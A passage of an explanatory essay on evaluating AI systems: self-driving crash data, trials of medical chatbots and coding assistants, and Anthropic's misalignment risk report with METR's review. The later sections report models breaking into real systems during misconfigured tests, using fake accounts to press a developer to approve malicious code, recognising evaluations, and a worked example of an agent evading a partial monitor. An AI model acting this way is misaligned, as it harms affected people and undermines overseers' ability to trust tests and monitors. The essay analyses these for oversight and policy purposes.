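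NHTSA has also required companies to report crashes since 2021. In June 2025 it amended the order, bringing the threshold for property damage closer to the one for human drivers. Before that, IIHS explains, a car that scraped its underside on the way into a parking lot counted as a crash. But companies still don't have to report their mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. For Cruise, Zoox and the others, IIHS could count crashes but not calculate a rate. A company with a poor record has a reason to keep its mileage private. A federal rule requiring the figure would cost very little, since every operator already knows how far its cars have driven.

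Britain has chosen a more demanding standard. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a vehicle before it can legally count as self-driving. The vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally, and the government judges this using safety principles that must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and can commit an offence by withholding safety information. The government planned to have the whole system in place in the second half of 2027.

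A careful and competent driver is better than the average one. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and according to figures Kalra and Paddock cite, alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal American crashes. If careful drivers had half the average death rate, the zero-failure formula would require about 550 million miles instead of 275 million. Waymo's benchmark can't be used to judge whether its cars meet the British standard, because it covers all drivers and nobody records how many miles the sober and attentive ones drive. The company compares its software with a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver, but only in simulations.

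Another advantage of the British test is that it covers traffic offences as well as crashes. The Act counts a vehicle as driving legally only if its risk of committing a traffic offence is acceptably low, so a car that repeatedly drives into closed lanes could fail without hitting anyone.

Tesla's claims for its driver-assistance software are much harder to assess than Waymo's. The version it sells as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) requires a person to watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla publishes the distance its cars travel between crashes with the software on and compares it with an American average. But drivers prevent some crashes by correcting the software's mistakes, so the figure measures only the combined performance of software and driver. Tesla's cars are also newer than the average American car, and the comparison doesn't match individual streets and districts as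 Waymo's does. IIHS warns that supervising such a system is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much, so a better system could make its driver less attentive. In December 2025 California's DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The British Act makes it an offence to market a car in a way that is likely to confuse people about whether it can safely drive itself.

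## Trials of chatbots and coding assistants with real users

Chatbots are hard to judge because their results depend partly on the user, just as Tesla's crash figures measure the software and the driver together. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache has to decide what to mention and whether to believe the answer. A general-purpose model can therefore do very well when tested on its own but be of little help to its users.

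*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a health care provider.

### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in written scenarios. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions, and naming any condition on their list counted as correct.

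The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers.

Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it named one in a little under half of its answers.

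The conversations went wrong in two places. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because users had left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those 16 the user never added more. Second, users were hardly better than chance at picking out the models' correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, compared with 39% of the conditions in users' final answers.

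The models also made mistakes. When two users described the bleed around the brain in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) offers a good explanation for the gap. An exam question provides the relevant facts, selected and ordered, whereas a doctor has to get them from the patient. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A test that starts from a finished case leaves out the stage where doctors do much of their diagnostic work.

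Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted their results. They gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and found that a model could score over 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. They then replaced the participants with simulated patients played by GPT-4o, which named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, more often than real people did. The simulated patients were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients were either all right or all wrong about which course of action to take. They also tended to name the right conditions in different scenarios than real people did.

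The trial has some limits. The participants were not ill, and a payment of £2.25 gave them little reason to think hard about imagined symptoms. A frightened person might question the chatbot more carefully, or less. The models also date from 2024. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol answered 96.9% of 1,273 exam questions correctly. That score is little evidence of whether the problem has gone away, because the 2024 models could already identify the conditions when they had the whole scenario. Newer models would help their users more if they asked better questions and gave clearer advice. They may well do so, so the figure of 34.5% is not a reliable estimate for them.

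A more recent trial suggests that the design of the conversation matters. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, studied 802 American adults who used Google's health app to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Some talked to a chatbot that followed a structured procedure, and the others to a plain chatbot running on the same model. The structured chatbot did better in participants' reports and in the ratings of clinicians who did not know which chatbot they were judging. But everyone had a chatbot, so the trial doesn't show whether either version is better than a search engine. The clinicians' ratings were not significantly correlated with the participants', which is a good reason not to treat user satisfaction as evidence of good advice.

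Researchers still use simulated patients because they are cheap and nobody gets hurt. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a study of tools that tell patients how urgently they need care, GPT-5.2 ran one of the tools, played the patients and was a judge of the results. People also rated 40 cases, which was sensible because when a model fills all three roles, its own questions may be unusually easy for it to answer.

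### Experienced programmers

People can also be wrong about whether an AI system is helping them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR, which evaluates AI systems. The participants were 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large, well-known software projects. They earned $150 an hour and listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

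Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had predicted that AI would shorten them by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. Experts' predictions were further off: economists expected a saving of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

Earlier studies had found that AI speeds programmers up. In one that Becker and colleagues cite, programmers using AI finished a simple web server 56% faster, but that is a standard exercise, and the model had probably seen many similar programs in training. Other studies counted lines of code or submitted changes, which can increase just because AI writes longer code or people split their work into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by having programmers define each task before the coin toss.

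Their result applies to a narrow setting. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the programmers knew the projects very well, so there was less for an assistant to add. Only 44% of the participants had used Cursor before. With just 16 people, the estimate was also imprecise, with a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 2% to 39% slower. Becker and colleagues warned that the slowdown might not hold for other work or for later models. METR (2025) considered the conclusion that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" much more robust than the conclusion that AI slows programmers down. If that is right, an employer can't rely on the staff's own estimates to find out whether a coding assistant works.

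### Why METR's second trial was harder to run

METR began another trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). It had data from 57 programmers on more than 800 tasks. For the ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals included zero.

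METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join the study. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI would cut the total from 36 hours to 18. But if the programmer keeps the long task out of the trial, the trial will find no saving. The real bias was probably much smaller, since METR judged that only a minority of programmers and tasks were missing. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably kept some people away as well.

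Other problems arose after the coin toss. Some programmers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Programmers who used AI agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

METR concluded that programmers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much faster. It is considering other study designs. One would assign each programmer, instead of each task, to work with or without AI, which would stop people from choosing tasks strategically. But even more people might then refuse to join, since half of them would have to give up AI for the whole study. Short, intensive trials with better pay may work better. People are less willing to join a control group when it means giving up a useful tool, so evidence that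 a tool works gets harder to collect as the tool improves.

### An AI consultant in Nairobi clinics

The most careful work on an AI assistant in ordinary medical practice comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda used GPT-4o to build AI Consult, which reads the clinical officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, and the officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing.

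*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the introduction of a tool called AI Consult at 15 Penda clinics, over 39,849 visits. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. Independent physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Errors were common in both groups. The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

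OpenAI paid for the study, and some of its employees helped write it. Random assignment protects reasonably well against bias from that source, as does the fact that the physicians didn't know which group each visit came from. The physicians saw only the notes, however, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write longer ones, which can make the same care look better. That problem is harder to rule out. The physicians also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, though random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference rather than create a false one.

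Penda had to work hard to get these results. In the first month, clinicians who could see the tool's red alerts left about as many unresolved as a comparison group, for whom the tool ran silently. Penda then made the tool faster, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote it, and showed clinicians how their figures compared with other people's. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the other group. Treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool in the first month, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and 13% lower afterwards.

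It is less clear that patients got better. About 3.8% of those whose clinicians had AI Consult said eight days later that they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. Their answers may also be a poor guide to the quality of care, because patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones. Visits with AI Consult also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes instead of 13.

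A trial designed mainly to measure patient outcomes followed almost immediately, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death, a missed diagnosis, an unplanned hospital visit and coming back with unresolved symptoms.

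Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment could reverse the direction of the difference because the patients in the two groups came from very different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 of the patients with AI Consult and 401 of those without it.

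This result is much stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. That was optimistic, because many failures have nothing to do with what the clinician wrote or prescribed. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Detecting a fall of that size, from 2% to 1.5%, would take about 32,000 patients by the standard sample-size formula, with their allowance for patients who share a clinician.

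AI Consult did improve the clinicians' work. An expert panel reviewed 2,000 visits and found that the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher with the tool. The panel found no serious harm caused by the tool, although the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. The model cost about four cents per patient, less than the 15 cents saved on antibiotics.

Clinicians often didn't fully follow the tool's advice, though. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% to be at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases and partly in 57%, and the panel thought they were justified in how far they followed it in only 28%. Unlike in the earlier study, nobody gave them extra encouragement to use the tool. That study ended four days before the trial began, and some of the control group may have used the tool in it and learned from doing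 so. Both would reduce the measured benefit.

### What each kind of test can establish

The Kenyan trial looks unimpressive beside a result that Microsoft published four months later. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported that its system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from a medical journal, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system got 80% right and physicians 47%. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, notes that the physicians were generalists, who would normally refer the hardest of these cases to a specialist.

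This was a more demanding test than an exam, because the system had to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order. The result shows an ability to diagnose. But the answers came from written cases, and real patients may forget to mention a symptom or ignore the advice. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients and says that a hospital study is planned. MAI-DxO could diagnose far better than AI Consult and still make little difference in a clinic where most patients recover anyway.

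| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Whether a model can answer a fixed set of questions | Whether people would give it the same information, or use its answers |
| Simulated user | Whether a model can get through a whole conversation | Whether real people behave like the simulation |
| Randomised trial | Whether a tool changes results for the people and tasks in the trial | Other settings, later models and rare harms |
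| Staged rollout | Whether a tool changes results in normal work, if chance decides who gets it first | Whether the groups already differed, if chance doesn't decide |
| Monitoring in use | Whether errors or incidents become more common, including rare ones | What would have happened without the tool |

Benchmarks and simulated users are still useful, and they are cheaper than trials with real users. A model that fails a benchmark of basic medical knowledge doesn't need to be tested on patients. A good score is much weaker evidence of how a model will perform with them, particularly now that some models can detect when they are being tested. Researchers can run thousands of simulated conversations, each costing less than a clinic visit, and can find a dangerous answer in an afternoon. Simulation is therefore a reasonable way to decide which version of a chatbot to try on people.

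A staged rollout can provide almost as good evidence as a trial. Penda already wanted to introduce its tool gradually, so choosing the first clinicians at random gave it a control group at little extra cost. If it had started with volunteers, the better results might have come from the clinicians' enthusiasm rather than the tool.

Monitoring covers the most people and is the hardest to interpret. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than their output. METR's trials timed individual tasks, so they could not have revealed an effect on a whole company. But companies changed other things in the same period, so AI may not have caused all of these increases.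 METR (2026) makes a similar point in a report on a survey of AI use, describing such evidence as cheap and wide-ranging but usually subject to selection effects.

### One model with no single intended use

The British and Kenyan studies both tested GPT-4o. In Britain, people at home who used it were no better at choosing a course of action than people with a search engine, whereas in Kenya, clinical officers who used it made fewer errors. These results are compatible because the users, the task and the instructions to the model all differed. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that an agent's failures depend on how it is set up as well as on the model.

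This makes it hard to decide who should test a general-purpose model. Epic's sepsis model had one intended use, so Epic could have tested it in a range of hospitals. OpenAI can't test GPT-4o this way because customers use it for tasks as varied as homework and prescriptions. OpenAI can test the model's general abilities and its common or especially dangerous uses, but it can't test the model against every clinic's drug supply and working habits.

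Penda's staff found that an alert was of little use once the clinician had explained the treatment to the patient, so they moved the checks earlier. They also found that acknowledging one red alert could set off another, and that the tool slowed down badly when many clinicians used it at once. Testing GPT-4o alone would not have revealed these problems. But Penda had not trained the model and could not inspect its training data, so it could only try the model on its own cases and see what went wrong.

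The first Kenyan study worked well partly because the developer and the deployer ran it together. Penda supplied the clinics, and OpenAI supplied money and a panel of physicians. Most deployers can't expect this much help. They also may not have to produce any evidence. Kenya's medical device regulator, for example, decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. When someone at home asks ChatGPT about a headache, there is no separate deployer to test the system locally. OpenAI both builds the model and runs the service, so only OpenAI can run a trial with its users.

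### Whether a trial can finish in time

Trials of AI tools can be fairly quick, but publication is often slow. PATH (2025), a global health organisation, announced the second Kenyan study in March 2025, and enrolment took 12 weeks. Agweyu and colleagues submitted their paper in December, and the journal accepted it the following June. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026. METR, by contrast, released its first result within weeks of its trial ending.

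By the time a trial is published, a stronger model is usually available. Korom and colleagues had the clinicians' notes rated by GPT-4.1 and o3, two OpenAI models that were newer and better than the one they were testing. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do. They report using the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but enrolment began in April, so unless the date is wrong, some patients may have had a different version.

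The larger a trial is, the more likely the model is to be replaced before it ends. At the pace of the Kenyan trial, enrolling 32,000 patients would take about nine months. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events like deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, which at that pace would mean over two years of enrolment. Few deployers would keep the same model for that long. A larger network of clinics could finish sooner, but would have to get many more clinicians to use the tool properly.

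Some of these findings will stay relevant longer than others. The 19% slowdown applies to tools that hardly anyone would choose now. The finding that programmers misjudged their own speed is likely to last longer because it is about people. So is the finding that patients leave out important symptoms, although a better model may ask about them.

A deployer could also keep a trial running when the model changes. Penda, for example, could leave a small, randomly chosen group of clinicians without AI Consult and compare their visits with everyone else's after each update. Before switching, it could run the new model without showing clinicians its alerts and have physicians check them. The comparison group is the difficult part because people must agree to work without a tool their colleagues have, which many programmers in METR's study would not do.

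## A frontier developer's safety claim and its outside review

Penda's researchers could count errors with and without their AI tool. A developer that wants to show its models won't cause a catastrophe has no such errors to count, because the catastrophe has not happened and nobody would run a trial that might cause one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to make this case in its *Risk Report* (2026), which came out on 14 August and covers its models as of 15 July. The report concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, was low.

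Anthropic mainly worries that a model with extensive access to an organisation's systems could tamper with the organisation's work or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. The company lists eight ways this could happen, including planting flaws in code, poisoning the training data of later models, and copying itself to outside computers. The most capable models it covers are Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, which Anthropic's staff already used heavily, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

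"Low" was a higher risk rating than before. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible", and Anthropic still rated it very low in February 2026. SiliconANGLE reports that the company raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

### The evidence Anthropic offered

Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds and argues differently about each.

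| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| Known, because staff have seen it | The expected harm is low, and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe |
| Unknown, severe and present across most situations | It is very unlikely to exist, and safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe |
| Unknown, severe and present only in certain situations | The expected harm is low, and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe |

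The evidence includes tests of the models' behaviour, monitoring of their use inside the company, and the record of earlier models trained in similar ways. Anthropic's researchers have also deliberately trained misaligned models and found the bad behaviour easy to notice.

Much of this depends on a claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around oversight without being caught. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before testing, that a model is severely misaligned. A clean result reduces that chance to about 1% if the tests would catch 90% of such models, but only to about 8% if they would catch 20%.

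Anthropic's own searches show how hard it is to know how far to trust a clean result. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, which found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. The scan missed some relevant transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, the group that ran the programmer trials, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The second search is fairly reassuring, but the risk report's July cut-off came before anyone knew about the fourth incident.

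Safeguards can also be missing where people assume they are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, ending in April 2026, that Anthropic disclosed in the same risk report. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) highlights two more disclosures. Agents with access to sensitive resources had run unmonitored, and training had put the models' written reasoning under "grading pressure", which could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to whoever checks it. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these problems, but they make its safeguards look less dependable.

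### METR's review

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic had aligned them well or had good safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version.

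METR's review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication or redact any part of it, but did neither. In response to Anthropic's comments, METR made minor changes to the wording and methodology but did not change its conclusions.

METR therefore thinks that Anthropic's conclusion is probably true but that Anthropic has not proved it. An advertiser can similarly make a correct claim without a reasonable basis for it. In the terms of *Schaffer*, Anthropic met a burden of production by presenting 186 pages of argument and evidence. Whether it met a burden of persuasion depends on the standard of proof. It might pass on a preponderance of the evidence, since METR's best guess agrees with it, but it would fail if it had to rule out misalignment with confidence. The higher standard seems right when the possible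 harm is catastrophic.

The reason for the low rating matters because limited capability is only a temporary protection. If a later model can cause a catastrophe, the case for using it will have to rest on alignment tests and safeguards, which METR found weak. By the time the review came out, METR had evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

Anthropic also lost nothing by falling short. A rule requiring proof before release would have kept Model 2 out of use until the company had a better argument, but its staff were using the model before the report appeared. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported slowing some training to improve safety after the recent incidents (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*), but each company made that decision itself.

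### Tests that a model can recognise

A frontier model may behave well only because it recognises a test, whereas Epic's sepsis model gives a patient the same score whether or not anyone is studying it. This problem was already the main disagreement in METR (2026), a March review of Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic believes its tests are reasonably reliable despite the problem, but the August report lists it as a limitation.

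In December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. At that rate, only about 40 cases in a 1,000-case test would show how the model behaves when it doesn't consider this possibility.

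The 96% figure does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test, or that it will behave badly in use. The model may also have considered that it was being tested without believing it. To learn whether the model can tell tests from real work, one would need to know how often it has the same suspicion during real work. If the rate were 5%, the test would be a poor guide to the model's behavior in use, whereas at 90% the suspicion would hardly help the model tell the two apart.

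A model that thinks it is in a test may even behave worse. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test and connected it to the real internet. If Claude believed this, it had less reason to hold back, so some of its behaviour may have come from mistaking the real internet for a simulation.

AISI had a similar problem when it asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, this time with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push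 Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test. Either would produce the same good results, so repeating the test can't settle the disagreement. Researchers would need tests that the models don't recognise, or evidence from actual use.

Companies often gather evidence from use by having one AI model monitor another's actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make this monitoring possible and found that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

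### What a safety case contains

A safety case consists of a claim, an argument for it, evidence for each step, and the conditions under which the argument holds. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms. Anthropic's argument about misalignment, with its eight numbered claims and list of limitations, has much the same form. Here is an outline of a safety case for an invented company that uses an AI agent to write software.

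| Part | Outline |
|---|---|
| Claim | For the next three months, the agent will not get a dangerous hidden flaw into released software |
| Argument | Such a flaw would take at least four separate changes to the code. A monitor reads every change, and staff stop the agent if the monitor flags one |
| Evidence | The monitor caught 60% of the flawed changes that testers planted, and logs show that it read every change |
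| Conditions | The model and its permissions stay the same, the agent's flaws are no harder to spot than the testers' flaws, and missing one flaw doesn't make the monitor more likely to miss the next |

The chance that the monitor misses all four changes is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. If it reads only a random half of the agent's changes, it has a 30% chance of catching each one, and the chance of missing all four rises to 24%. If the agent can tell which half the monitor reads, it can put all four changes in the other half, and the monitor will catch none. The outline gives a critic specific things to check, such as whether the logs are complete, but it doesn't make the claim true.

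The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to reach a particular conclusion. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that work on the safety case had suffered from a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for decades. Anthropic's use of earlier models' records carries a similar risk, since a newer model may be able to do things that the earlier ones could not.

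Developers know the most about their systems, so it would be hard to take the job of showing that they work away from developers altogether. But somebody else has to look for the evidence they missed. Anthropic's report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. That may help find gaps in the reasoning, but it can't count for much when the question is whether to trust Claude.

Cotra, who works at METR, thinks even an outside audit of a safety case may be premature, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify and there is no settled method for measuring the risk. She wants investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. In practice both approaches are needed, because a safety case for the monitor in the outline is worth little until someone has tried to get flawed code past it.

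### Auditors inside the company

Auditors can do this only if they have deep access. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported similar results from OpenAI, after one of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing how the company monitors its own AI agents. A reviewer who only read the companies' descriptions of their safeguards could easily have missed these weaknesses.

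Anthropic went further after METR's review of the misalignment section. On 15 October it announced that it would give six METR staff near-employee access and would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

Two documents from November show that more access can lead to a much more specific disagreement than a general doubt about whether the methods work. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, this time from speeding up AI research. But it considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress from before AI sped it up. Anthropic had said they had not.

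But the public can't check who is right. Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment, which Cotra hoped to avoid.

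Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. These ties would be a problem for a financial auditor. But METR has repeatedly published unwelcome findings. In a May review, for example, it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026).

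Gyges's better point is that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Bank supervisors have legal powers, whereas METR can only publish what it finds and hope Anthropic acts on it.

### What developers have to publish

The main American law is California's SB 53, which also contains the duty to report critical safety incidents. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models internally, which is the relevant requirement for an unreleased model like Model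 2. New York's RAISE Act is closely modelled on SB 53.

SB 53 does not set a maximum level of risk or require an independent audit. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic's rating could therefore be lawful even if it later proved wrong.

Developers also write the frameworks that the law makes them follow. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic created a separate "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its main safety policy and has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defends the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right about its contents, Anthropic could use a model like Model 2 internally without a convincing safety case and still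 comply with the framework.

The European Union asks for more through its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers who sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice also send the European Commission's AI Office a safety report on each model. The public never sees most of this material.

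## European law on testing before sale and proof after harm

The AI Act also regulates AI systems with a particular purpose, such as sorting job applications or deciding welfare claims. If the purpose is *high-risk*, the developer (the Act says "provider") has to test the system before selling it and keep track of how it performs afterwards. If the system injures someone, a different law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), determines who pays and who has to prove what. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products and treats software, including AI, as a product. The directive covers products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026.

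Some AI systems are high-risk because they are, or are part of, products that already need an outside safety check under EU law, such as lifts and most medical devices. Others are high-risk because of how they are used, and the Act lists these uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. A developer can decide that a listed system is not high-risk, for example because it only does a narrow clerical task, but must document the reasons.

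The Act's list of high-risk uses includes granting and reclaiming public benefits, but a European copy of Michigan's MiDAS might escape the Act because the preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. That is a strange result, since a faulty rule does the same harm to a wrongly accused claimant whether a person wrote it or a computer learned it.

### What developers and deployers have to do

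| Article | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Developer | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks, and test the system before sale |
| 15 | Developer | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions |
| 43 | Developer | Complete a conformity assessment before sale |
| 60 | Developer | Protect the people involved in any real-world test before sale |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor it |
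| 72 | Developer | Collect and analyse data on performance for as long as the system is in use |

Article 9 requires the developer to choose its metrics and thresholds before testing, which stops a company from trying several measures and reporting the one that looks best. But the developer sets the thresholds, and Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, without giving a number. Epic could have met the duty to declare accuracy with the figures it reported for its first sepsis model, which were correct under its own definition of sepsis but not much help to a hospital. A European hospital would at least have received those figures with the product, whereas American hospitals are about to lose their right to similar disclosures.

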